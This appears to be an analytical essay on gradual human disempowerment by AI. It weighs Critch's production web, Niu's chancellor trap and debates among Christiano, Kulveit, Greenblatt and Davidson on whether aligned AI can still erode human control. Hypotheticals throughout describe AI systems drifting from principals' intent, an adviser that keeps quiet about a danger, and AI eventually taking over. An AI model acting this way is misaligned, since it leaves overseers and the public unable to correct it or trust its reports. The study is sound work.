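Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate to keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or decline. By the time citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments could carry it out only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A much faster version starts with the release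 of free bargaining software and ends the same way.

Competition to produce drives all the versions. Critch calls it a control loop because it corrects departures from the trend, as a thermostat corrects for a draught. A company, bank or country that slows down loses business to one that doesn't.

Critch offers two explanations of the ending. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, with none mainly responsible, and the other is that competitive pressure gradually caused people to lose control of the world. He considers these as compatible as a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the human body. The first suggests giving every agent a strong aversion to pushing people aside, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, so he isn't dismissing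 work on aligning individual AI systems.

The retellings make the idea vivid, but they are weak evidence that the process is robust, because the same author chose the ending each time. The production web is also an imperfect example of the no-failure view, because the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training and end up at odds with human survival. Christiano objected that such companies would be failing their own shareholders. The food story avoids this objection because the chains' owners get the low costs they asked for, though its ending is much less severe.

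### How everyone can succeed and do worse

Critch's companies may have made mistakes, but the collective result can be bad even if nobody makes any. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked whether a theory about how to act can defeat its own aims. In his terms, people successfully follow a theory when they choose the available act that best achieves the aims it gives them. A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, they thereby achieve those aims less well than if nobody had.

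In a simple case, each commuter gets to work sooner by driving than by taking the bus, whatever the others do. If they all drive, the roads clog and everyone arrives later than if they had all taken the bus. No driver has made an error, since anyone who switched to the bus alone would arrive even later.

The families in the food story are in a similar position. Each family saves money by letting its shopping system buy the cheapest food, and one family's shopping cannot keep a farm in business. When every family does this, the farms disappear. A family that would have paid more to keep the farms ends up worse off by its own standards, although its shopping system did the best it could for that family at every step. A family that cares more about the lower bill has lost nothing, so Parfit's description applies only to the families that would have paid more, which the referendum suggests are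 the majority.

Parfit thought that whether this counts against the theory depends on what the theory is for. The self-interest theory is advice to each person on how to do best for themselves. If everyone follows it and they all do worse, each person can still say that the advice was right for them, so Parfit concluded that the theory does not fail in its own terms.

Parfit reached a different conclusion about ordinary morality, under which parents should put their own children first. Suppose two parents can each protect either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater harm. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Because morality is supposed to guide everyone together, he argued that this is a defect and that ordinary morality needs revising.

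The chains follow both kinds of rule. A chain's duty to make money for its owners is meant for that company alone, and the owners have no complaint if following it makes them money. The laws of the country are meant for everyone, as morality is. If every company and family can obey them and the country still loses something that most of its people value more than what they gained, Parfit's reasoning suggests that the laws are defective. The no-failure view can still hold for those who obeyed the laws, but whether it holds for those responsible for making them is a harder question.

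### Delegation so far

Companies and governments already hand work to AI systems because the systems have become good at it. The AI company Anthropic, for example, uses its own Claude models in its work. This alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff could take the work back.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) addresses control more directly. It argues that leaders can keep the formal right to decide while the practical capacity to govern passes to whoever prepares their decisions. Niu's model is imperial China. Tang emperors found the regular bureaucracy too slow for urgent military orders, so they sent those orders through eunuchs at the inner court. The eunuchs began as messengers but gradually gained the authority to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and their office eventually had more power than the chancellor.

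On Niu's account, AI systems that search records, rank documents and draft decisions could acquire a similar position. Checking a polished draft against the original evidence takes much longer than approving it, so busy officials will usually approve it without checking. The official in the food story still has the right to refuse any of the four hundred drafts that arrive each day, but has no time to check them.

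Niu also tests one part of this argument statistically. If digital administration absorbs failures before outsiders notice them, the public should hear about fewer failures as a government becomes more digital. The test covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, it records whether any incident appeared in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports. It then relates that record to the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online government services. The analysis follows changes within each country, so lasting differences between countries do not affect the result.

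The countries tended to have fewer years with a recorded incident as their online services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a year had any recorded incident. This result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second model gave a significant result, but only six of the ten countries contributed to that estimate, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. Better online services had no clear connection with the number of incidents per inhabitant.

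These data don't directly measure who controls a government's decisions. They count publicly known incidents, including those at private companies, which have little to do with a government's online services. Niu presents the test as a check on whether the idea is plausible and accepts that it can't distinguish governments that prevent failures from governments that hide them.

Niu points to cases in which records showed little sign of serious harm. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Officials could review each file, but in practice they could hardly ever overturn the algorithm's label. Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, made it similarly difficult for people to challenge the debts it claimed they owed. However, both systems wronged people and public bodies let it happen, so these cases are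 poor examples of delegation in which nothing fails. Official inquiries also eventually exposed both cases, which suggests that correction was still possible, but slow.

Delegating to AI is only the first step in losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of people's meaningful influence, and the loss of any realistic way to restore it. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, because people who delegate may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anthropic's use of Claude is an example of delegation, and Niu's history and data are evidence of eroded influence at most. Neither shows that people can no longer reverse what they have done. People in the food story can't, but that case is invented and its author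 stipulates the loss.

### The regulator that never acted

The main difficulty for the no-failure view is that public bodies could have intervened. In the production web, regulators fall behind the companies. In the food story, nobody in government checks during the fifteen years whether the country could still buy its food without AI. If a regulator should have checked, then a component did fail. If no such regulator existed, the system lacked a component it needed, and it is less clear that anyone failed.

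Barrett and colleagues count both rules that regulators never made and rules too vague for anyone to apply as missing safety constraints. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident can reasonably treat these alike, since the remedy in each case is for somebody to set adequate limits. But deciding whether anything failed requires asking who had the duty and the power to set them.

Suppose the country had a food security agency that was legally required to make sure people could take over from the buying systems, and it never checked. The agency plainly failed its principal, the public, so the no-failure view is false of that country. The case is less clear if the agency had three inspectors and no access to the systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that regulators' lack of money and competence tends to be the biggest obstacle to dealing with structural problems inside a country. Inspectors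 who do all they can with too little may have met their own standard, and then the responsibility shifts to the parliament that set their budget.

The food story as told contains no such agency. The ministry had to decide subsidy claims, set quotas and draft regulations, and it did all three faster than before. Parliament could have created an agency, but it answered to voters who were enjoying lower prices and who later removed a government for raising them. The voters answered to no one, and each had one vote among millions and little reason to study wholesale buying. On the no-failure view, then, people acted reasonably at every level of responsibility.

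Several ordinary reasons could explain why nobody creates the missing regulator. Those that Barrett and colleagues give include that technology may change faster than institutions can respond and that no single body may feel responsible. Governments and companies may also be unable to agree on which limits to set, even if they all want some.

The case that nobody failed is stronger between countries. The ministry in the food story automated its work partly because the neighbouring country had done so, and no authority stood above the two countries to stop them both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider the problem harder between countries for the same reason. They quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. An adversary could reason the same way, and a government that cannot bind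 its rivals may have no better choice than to keep up with them.

But governments have sometimes bound themselves by treaty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. So the absence of an agreement may be somebody's fault, for example if one government refused to negotiate. Critch also accepts that competition varies between industries and has sometimes raised standards. If a regulator or a treaty could have worked, its absence is part of the explanation for the loss of control, along with competition.

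The verdict also depends on its timing. The day after the referendum, the minister could switch the systems off only by letting food run short, so keeping them on was defensible. Fifteen years earlier, the ministry was using AI to shorten a seven-month wait for subsidies, and few people would have called that a failure either. At some point in between, probably on an ordinary day, the country lost its last chance to go back without serious harm.

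Whether anyone failed that day depends on whether a government owes its people a way to reverse what it delegates. If it has no such duty, the ministry met its standard and the no-failure view holds for the food story. If it does, the ministry broke that duty while fulfilling all its others, and would have done so even if every AI system it used had worked perfectly.

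## The view that some AI system or institution must have failed

The food story leaves out whether the ministry's drafting system ever tells a minister, over fifteen years, that the country is forgetting how to buy its own food. If the system saw the danger and kept quiet, it failed a minister who would certainly have wanted to know. Supporters of the hidden-failure view expect a similar gap in every believable story of this kind.

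This would undercut the reduction claim and the no-failure view, which both start from a success-based account. If the drafting system failed the minister, the case is ordinary misalignment that engineers already work on, and there is no success to redescribe as a misalignment of society. If the ministry ignored a clear warning, the AI systems still have component alignment, so a success-based account survives in a narrow sense. But then the no-failure view is false, and someone looking for the cause can point to the ministry instead of the whole civilization.

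A writer can always stipulate that the machines in a story are aligned, so critics ask whether the story is still believable. They pick one decision and ask why an aligned system would have made it.

### Where an aligned firm's money goes

Critch's story of the production web describes automated companies that eventually use up what people need to live. Soon after he published it, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the management software in the story was clearly not aligned with the companies' owners. Critch asked whether she had inferred this from the bad ending or from a particular decision by one of the systems.

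Christiano replied that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. He asked which of its decisions would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition, he argued, explains why companies produce and reinvest a great deal, but not what they do with the proceeds. Shareholders need food and oxygen, so a company that served them would work as hard to secure these as to secure electricity for its factories. Its automated chief executive would also explain to the board where things were heading long before their survival was at risk.

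Critch replied that by then the board would have given up such meetings. At first the automated executive checks in regularly and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to manage without them. Even if the executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Each board wants the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which competition law makes harder. Critch considered the executive highly aligned because it did what the board asked, and he blamed the outcome on the boards' failure to bargain.

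The two men also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so a company could make a long series of almost perfectly aligned decisions and end up far from what its owners wanted. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but if a system keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, he considered it "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back, when your only protection would have been to check on them every day.

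Christiano is right about the ending, because a company that lets its shareholders suffocate is not doing what its principal intends. Critch agreed to call the companies misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned". His answer works better for the earlier stages, when the boards knowingly accept less accurate decisions in exchange for speed, because the executive has followed its instructions and given them fair warning.

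They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve its owners. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He considered an investor who reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on living well, while investors on average reinvest 99 percent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share would fall by closer to a third, which helps his argument. Either way, the investor would be thousands of times richer than before.

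Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he expected companies that ignored human values to gain an important early advantage. In his example, some businesses in one country begin to pursue efficiency for its own sake, too gradually to alarm anyone. That country pulls ahead, and its rival copies the practice to keep up. Christiano asked why these businesses would do better than people who cared about other things and still invested for the future. Critch suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate unusually well. Christiano doubted this, because an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose money. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. However, companies that served their shareholders faithfully could make the same agreement.

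Christiano's objection therefore depends on the claim that a company can stay competitive while answering to its owners. If it can, the production web ends in extinction only because the companies are misaligned. Critch gave reasons to doubt the claim but did not work through an example of a faithful company that has to abandon its shareholders to survive.

The food story holds up under the same question, because the chains' owners got the low costs they asked for. Another participant in the discussion noted that raising the share price isn't the same as benefiting the shareholders, and an owner who voted for local farms has lost something that the share price doesn't measure. Still, this owner could sell the shares or give the buying system new instructions. It is also easier to believe that aligned systems could produce this milder ending.

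### Warnings from aligned advisers

In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman extended Christiano's argument to governments. A few powers control much of the world economy, few enough to negotiate with each other, and they already regulate companies and fight wars for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, leaders would learn that the catastrophe would kill them too. Shulman concluded that good alignment between each AI system and its operator "basically blocks the scenarios" in Critch's post. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

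Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument about advice in 2025 in response to Kulveit and colleagues. He claimed that gradual disempowerment would not threaten humanity's existence if each AI system reliably served its own principal. People would ask their AI advisers what would happen if they ran a company or a government in a certain way, and would choose differently if it meant losing all their power. The leaders of an organisation would not let an AI system bypass them to pursue the organisation's official mission, because they would be giving up power they already had. Shareholders and voters would have AI representatives too, and could remove managers who worked against them. If a few organisations still went wrong, the courts and the rest of society could contain them.

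Greenblatt expected selfishness to be enough for this argument to work, since board members and politicians who want to keep their power will vote to keep it. He added in passing that problems that require coordination might be different. He also accepted that everyone's pursuit of power could in principle leave everyone with almost none, but he didn't think Kulveit and colleagues had made a plausible case for it.

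Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimated how much control individual people have even now. A prime minister or a chief executive has personal aims, but spends most of their time serving the institution in return for status and money. He also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align AI systems with individual people. He imagined someone asking an AI adviser about gradual disempowerment. The adviser politely confirms the danger and says that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. But it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because many of its overseers work there, so it offers mental health advice instead.

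If this adviser's principal is the state or the company that runs it, then it has not failed, because it has done what its principal intends, even though it lets down the citizen who asked. Greenblatt's argument therefore requires the people who stand to lose control to have aligned advisers of their own. He acknowledged that his case would be in trouble if good representation was unlikely.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that even this would not be enough. If everyone gets a personal AI system, companies and governments will surely have their own, and they can pay for more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but the company still relies on human brains, so a clever opponent has a chance of outwitting it. A cheap AI system has less chance against the most expensive one available. A company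 can also design its AI systems to share information and work together, whereas personal AI systems serve people with many different aims.

Kulveit admits that this conclusion is uncertain, because nobody has a good theory of how differences in computing power affect bargaining. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reader suggested that a government could run a kind of parliament in which every citizen had an equally powerful AI representative. Another asked, as Christiano had, why companies would end up doing things that were catastrophic for their shareholders. The essay has no direct answer, because it deals with what companies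 might do to everybody else.

Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author objected to Greenblatt that there would be no time to consult people. When an AI system can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its managers to decide will lose to one that doesn't. He described two teams of people and AI systems that compete for a week, after which only the more powerful team survives. The people in the first team ask their AI system to make the team as powerful as possible, while those in the second add the condition that they stay in charge. He predicted that the first team would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

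Greenblatt questioned the setup, including the assumption that only one team can survive. The second team could ask its AI system to gain as much power as possible on the people's behalf, let it make all the decisions for now, and choose later how to use the resources. It would then compete as hard as the first team, except for the small share of resources needed to keep its people alive. By his estimate, feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1 percent of world output today. If luck gave either team a head start of up to three months, the second team would win almost half the time.

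The second team's chances would be worse if alignment were unsolved. Suppose it spends a month trying to make its AI system safe while the first team does not. The second team then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If its safety work succeeds in half of these cases, its overall chance of success is one in six. Greenblatt argued that in this version the second team loses because alignment is difficult, so the story fits the hidden-failure view.

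Greenblatt thinks people can safely hand over decisions, and that "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits". For this to work, the AI system would have to stay loyal through a long period in which its users understood little of what it was doing. His opponent had a weaker kind of alignment in mind, and imagined an AI system that offers to build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. The system honestly asks whether its users want the successor, and they say yes. It has done what they intend, but after enough such decisions nobody may be left in control. Greenblatt's argument works if people refuse these offers, or if they would lose little by refusing.

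Honest advice also helps less with a problem that people can solve only by acting together. Suppose everyone in the food story had a perfectly honest, well-informed adviser from the start. The mother and the chains would know that cheap food would drive out the local farms, but none of them could do any more about it alone.

The minister is in a stronger position, because a single law applies to all the chains. Fifteen years before the referendum, a law could have required each chain to keep some trained buyers, at little cost to shoppers. A good adviser could have saved the country if the minister was willing to act. If the adviser never mentioned such a law, the hidden-failure view is right about the adviser, and if the minister ignored the advice, the view may be right about the ministry. Neither failure explains the pressure from the neighbouring country, since no minister can pass a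 law for both countries.

One commenter compared the problem to climate change, where scientists agree on the danger and governments still do too little. Shulman had expected leaders to treat the threat of extinction more like the threat of nuclear war, because they would fear for their own lives. That may be true of a sudden catastrophe with a known date, but a loss of control that brings lower prices every year for fifteen years seems much closer to climate change.

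It is also uncertain whether better advice would help rival governments cooperate. One *Gradual Disempowerment* author said his main open question was whether coordination problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter at the same time. AI diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also rush to make threats they could not take back, and a government with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated agreement for fear of a trap. Nobody has yet tested this with AI systems that advise governments on such conflicts.

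Duvenaud argued in his interview with Wiblin that competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI was perfectly aligned. But elsewhere he has called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". He credits Greenblatt and others with the point that AI systems aligned with one person or organisation would at some stage start working on the problem for their principals. He therefore comes close to the reduction claim and concedes part of the critics' argument. The remaining disagreement is about whether those systems would start early enough and whether their principals could act on the results.

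### Who ends up with the power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues that convincing versions of the story depend on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining most of the power. Like Wiblin, he points out that people without wages can still own assets, and he adds that their AI systems could invest for them. He finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies could lose power to AI systems that were aligned with them. He guesses that the remaining risks are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. In a discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a critic similarly thought that someone would probably get massively rich.

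If Davidson is right, many success-based accounts do not describe control transfer as defined here, because most people would lose their influence to other people. His argument depends on whether those who formally own and command AI systems would keep real power over them.

Kulveit disputed this in a reply to the post. He noted that Britain's tax authority, whose history goes back to the customs officers of the thirteenth century, still collects money in the name of His Majesty. Kings once had a large say in what these officers collected and could spend the money, but the king now has practically no say. Owners of AI companies might likewise keep their titles but lose the power that used to come with them.

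Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and other countries then surrendering, which is the familiar story of an AI takeover. The objection weakens the comparison as an example of gradual loss, but Kulveit's narrower point still holds, since someone can keep a legal title after losing the power that came with it.

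Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about property. Kulveit argued that people who live on investments or redistributed taxes depend more on the state to protect their income. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a worker who loses his savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This supports Kulveit's claim that most people would become vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the officials who control the state would also lose power.

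Kulveit asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they served the state in general, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed, and no person would hold real power. If they served the president personally, a republic would turn into a dictatorship, and its institutions and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals, and why a system that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit answered that these systems would serve the institution's own interests, which may be quite different from its stated purpose. A defender of the hidden-failure view can reply that somebody made a bad choice in giving the systems those goals.

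Kulveit and Davidson disagreed mainly about the meaning of "aligned". Kulveit said his account needed neither misalignment nor a concentration of power if "aligned" meant roughly that an AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. If it meant that the system does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agreed with Davidson.

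On the stronger meaning, Davidson's claim is true almost by definition. A system that did what humanity would want on reflection would not let people lose control unless they would want that too. The claim is therefore informative only on the weaker meaning, which is also closer to component alignment. Davidson accepted the weaker meaning and said that, even with such systems, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power. Another reader pointed out that AI systems that met this standard presumably wouldn't seek power either. So Davidson's comparison doesn't show how dangerous gradual disempowerment would be if AI systems did meet that standard.

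A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* offered a case that fits the weaker meaning. A leader might knowingly agree to let an AI system take over in a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Each such bargain would put pressure on other leaders to accept similar terms, because those who refused might lose their position in the meantime. The AI system in this case is honest and keeps its side of the deal. If leaders would make such bargains, defenders of the hidden-failure view would have to blame an institution, perhaps a government that should have prohibited them.

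Davidson takes one version of gradual disempowerment more seriously, in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power. He thinks it may be plausible but isn't convinced. This version resembles Critch's long series of almost perfect decisions. Each system would fall slightly short of what its principal wanted, perhaps by too little for anyone to notice, and the damage would build up across many systems. This version supports the hidden-failure view, although an engineer who examined one system at a time might never find the failure.

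### Moving the burden to another institution

Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) criticises how people respond to these arguments. When asked how the economy will keep serving people who no longer work, they say the state will tax the AI companies and share out the money. When asked what will keep the state honest, they may say democracy or public opinion. When asked what will protect public opinion from AI-made media, they may point back to the economy, because people will buy the media that are good for them. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which a swindler keeps moving a pea between cups. One commenter explained that specialists in one part of society tend to assume that a part they know less about will solve the problem.

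The complaint is fair when nobody examines the last institution in the chain. But relying on another institution isn't a mistake if it is strong enough and doesn't depend on the same AI systems. In the 1980s version of the food story, people who said parliament would protect the farms would have been right. Greenblatt and Davidson also gave reasons for each institution they relied on. Greenblatt explained why shareholders would vote to protect their power, and Davidson discussed the economy, culture and the state one by one.

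Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* can also shift the burden of proof. A co-author objected that Davidson had considered the economy in isolation from culture and politics. Davidson replied that if all three start out in good order, he couldn't see why they wouldn't keep one another that way. This is a reasonable question, and pointing out that the three are linked can't answer it.

Some readers rejected the complaint. One told Kulveit that most people found the scenario unlikely after hearing a short summary and had no reason to spend more time on it. Kulveit replied that he was describing people who did engage with the argument. Another reader suggested that both sides work through examples in much more detail. Someone who says the state will handle the problem could describe what that state might look like in five years, who would still work in it, and what those people could do without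 AI.

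## What a market or a civilization could be misaligned with

Supporters of the hidden-failure view look for an AI system or institution that failed its principal, so they have something to measure the failure against. The reduction claim places the failure in a whole market or civilization, which has no principal. Nobody hired the national food market or gave it instructions, so anyone who calls it misaligned has to say what it is misaligned with.

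A market or a civilization could be misaligned with a purpose that designers gave it, or with the goals it has as an agent in its own right. It could also be misaligned with the combined preferences of the people in it, or with their interests, whether or not they express them.

### A designed purpose

The founders of the supermarket chain set it up to make money by selling food, and the drafters of a constitution usually say what they want the state to do. A firm or a state can therefore stray from its purpose much as an AI system can stray from its developers' intent. Anyone who uses the designers' intent as the target has to establish what it was, which is hard if the constitution is two centuries old and its drafters disagreed. They also have to accept that an aligned system can be terrible. An administration that a colonial power sets up to extract rubber is aligned as long as it supplies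 the rubber.

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, argued that a market has no purpose of its own. He distinguished an order that someone creates by putting each part in its place from a spontaneous order, which forms when the parts follow rules and respond to their surroundings. His example was iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet, which form chains of a predictable general shape, though the exact position of each chain depends on the weight and roughness of every filing. Families, farms, firms and governments are organisations with purposes, but the society that connects them is a spontaneous order without a purpose of its own.

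Hayek thought this was an advantage. An organisation can use only what its organiser knows, while a market uses what everyone in it knows. A manufacturer who sees the price of aluminium fall relative to magnesium can switch metals without finding out why it fell. The people in a market also have different aims and no agreed ranking of needs. At best, such a market reaches a point where nobody could have more of anything without somebody else having less. There are many such points, and without an agreed ranking, nobody can say which is best. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, Hayek (1968) proposed a new word, "catallaxy", for the market order because he thought "economy" misled people into judging a market as if it were a household with a single list of priorities.

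Hayek's argument is a reason not to call the market in the food story misaligned. The farmers lost their customers because shoppers found better offers. He held that losses like theirs must not count against the wider, less visible gains from letting a market adapt, because adaptation is likely to improve everyone's chances in the long run.

But people can still judge a market by their own purposes. Hayek did so himself when he described a good society as one that makes the chances of anyone picked at random as great as possible. He also accepted that a spontaneous order benefits people only if they follow suitable rules, and that they can deliberately improve some of these rules. Carl Menger, the founder of Hayek's school of economics, went further. According to Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, he thought that people had no reason to approve of an institution just because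 it was unplanned, and that unplanned law had often harmed the common good. Hayek's reason for disregarding the farmers' losses also depends on adaptation improving people's chances. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that adaptation would do this in an economy that no longer needed people's work.

Timothy Sandefur objected in Cato Unbound (2009) that designed and spontaneous orders do not differ in principle. Some markets support his view. In 2005, the European Union launched a market in greenhouse gas permits to reduce emissions. If emissions had risen, critics could fairly have said that the market had failed in its purpose. Legislators have also shaped food markets, but only parts of them and for different reasons. Unless a god designed it, a civilization has no designed purpose to be misaligned with.

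### The goals of a group agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and aims for how they should be, and it can act on those aims based on its beliefs. A group can meet these conditions if its members have procedures for reaching shared views and acting on them. Firms and states usually have such procedures, but people who only share a postcode do not.

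A group's views can also differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three officials in the food story have to decide whether the state should pay to keep some trained human buyers. They agree that it should if the AI buying systems could fail and the money is available, but not otherwise.

| | Could the systems fail? | Is there money? | Keep the buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
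| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To act consistently, the committee needs a different procedure, such as voting only on whether the systems could fail and whether there is money, and letting those answers determine the decision. It would then keep the buyers even though two of its three members oppose this. So someone who measures a group against its own goals may be using a target that most of its members reject.

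The country in the food story is a group agent by this test. It held a referendum and its parliament passed a law, but it did not get its farms back, so it failed by its own standard. However, a misaligned AI system typically competently pursues a goal that its principal does not share. The country has the goal its voters chose but cannot carry it out, so its failure is closer to a lack of ability than to misalignment.

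A market as a whole has no procedure for adopting a belief or an aim. Under Korinek and Balwit's looser test of agency, one could still say that a market pursues low costs. But if observers infer that goal from the market's behaviour, the behaviour can hardly depart from it.

A civilization has no body that can adopt goals for it either, so nobody can say that it has strayed from its own goals. Most of the world's states vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but few of its resolutions are binding.

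### The combined preferences of the members

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by how far a system satisfies what people want, so their definition does not require a designer or a group agent. It can apply to firms, states, markets and civilizations, provided that people's preferences can be combined into a consistent ranking. Majority voting does not guarantee such a ranking, even with three voters and three options.

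Suppose the country can bring local farming back and accept higher prices ("farms"), keep the cheap food but pay for a reserve of trained human buyers through taxes ("reserve"), or leave things as they are ("cheap"). Anna wants the farms most and worries about relying on machines. Ben worries about the machines too, but he can't afford higher prices. Carla likes things as they are, but if she has to pay more, she would rather pay for farms than for buyers with nothing to do.

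| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Farms | Reserve | Cheap |
| Ben | Reserve | Cheap | Farms |
| Carla | Cheap | Farms | Reserve |

Anna and Carla prefer farms to reserve, Anna and Ben prefer reserve to cheap, and Ben and Carla prefer cheap to farms. So whichever option the country chooses, two of its three voters would prefer the same alternative.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In this example, whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. If the country votes on farms against reserve and then puts the winner against cheap, cheap wins. If it starts with reserve against cheap, reserve wins and then loses to farms. So "what the voters want" depends partly on the order of the votes.

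Cycles do not always occur. If the options lie along a line, such as from low to high farm spending, and all voters prefer options closer to their own favourite, there is an option that no other can beat. The referendum in the food story offered only two options, so it could not produce a cycle, and seventy percent is a clear result. But we can't tell from it whether the reserve of trained buyers would have beaten local farming.

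Preferences are also easy to combine when people agree. Nearly everyone would rank human extinction last, so it would lose to any other option. Combined preferences therefore give a clear standard for judging the end of Critch's production web, in which humanity dies out, even if they give none for food policy. A defender of the reduction claim who relies on combined preferences has the strongest case in the most extreme stories.

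### Whose aims count

Adding up preferences also requires deciding whose preferences to include. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system can be aligned for one principal and misaligned for another. He separates three sources of misalignment. A system's formal objective may not match what its principal wants, or the principal may be unable to see what the system is doing. Even without these problems, the system may serve some people at the expense of others.

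The chain's buying system fits this last description. Its objective matches what the owners want, and they can check its results, but it has put farmers out of business. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who are directly involved in making, running or using a system, from "stakeholders", who are affected by it. He expects misalignment to be most serious when the two groups have different members, as with the chain's owners and the farmers.

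LaCroix concludes that the idea of being aligned with everyone in every respect is incoherent for a sufficiently complex system. People value conflicting things, so there are effectively no preferences that everyone shares, and the values that everyone accepts, such as fairness, are too vague to serve as an AI system's objective. He also expects alignment to become harder as a system becomes more general and affects a wider range of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a comparatively easy case because it had one precise task and few people had a stake in how it did that task. By the same reasoning, a civilization would be the hardest system to align.

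However, misalignment can depend on whose aims count and still be real, just as a debt is real even though it is always owed to somebody. A target that is too imprecise to run an AI system can also be precise enough for people to recognise a disaster. For example, "People should have enough to eat" is good enough for judging a famine, though it would be a poor instruction for a buying system.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measure this kind of dependence in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They define misalignment as the probability that two agents, picked at random from a population of people and AI systems, have conflicting goals in some area of life. They also adjust this probability for how much each agent cares about the area.

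One example from Kierans and colleagues involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. When the customer shops for groceries, their goals are roughly compatible, and misalignment is 0.09. When the system tempts the customer into buying household goods on impulse late at night, it is 0.42, which brings the average to 0.26. The researchers chose the degrees of conflict themselves, so these numbers illustrate the method and do not measure any actual shop.

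Suppose that a hundred people in the food story all want local farms back. Their misalignment is 0, because no two of them disagree. If ten AI buying systems whose goals completely conflict with theirs join the population, the score rises to about 0.17. With a hundred such systems, it is about 0.5. The score changes even though the people have no local farms in any of these cases. It depends on who belongs to the population, and each agent counts equally, even if ten of them control the entire food supply.

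Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power relations and whether an agent's actions turn out well for that agent. They suggest extending the model to states and corporations in future work. The current model measures disagreement, but people who agreed about everything could still lose control to AI.

Groups can also conflict without any fault in a larger whole. Chin and colleagues describe a "structural misalignment between human entities", in which AI companies pursue goals at odds with those of the communities their work affects. The communities arguably lose control as a result, which gives them a complaint against the companies, but showing that civilization is misaligned takes a further argument.

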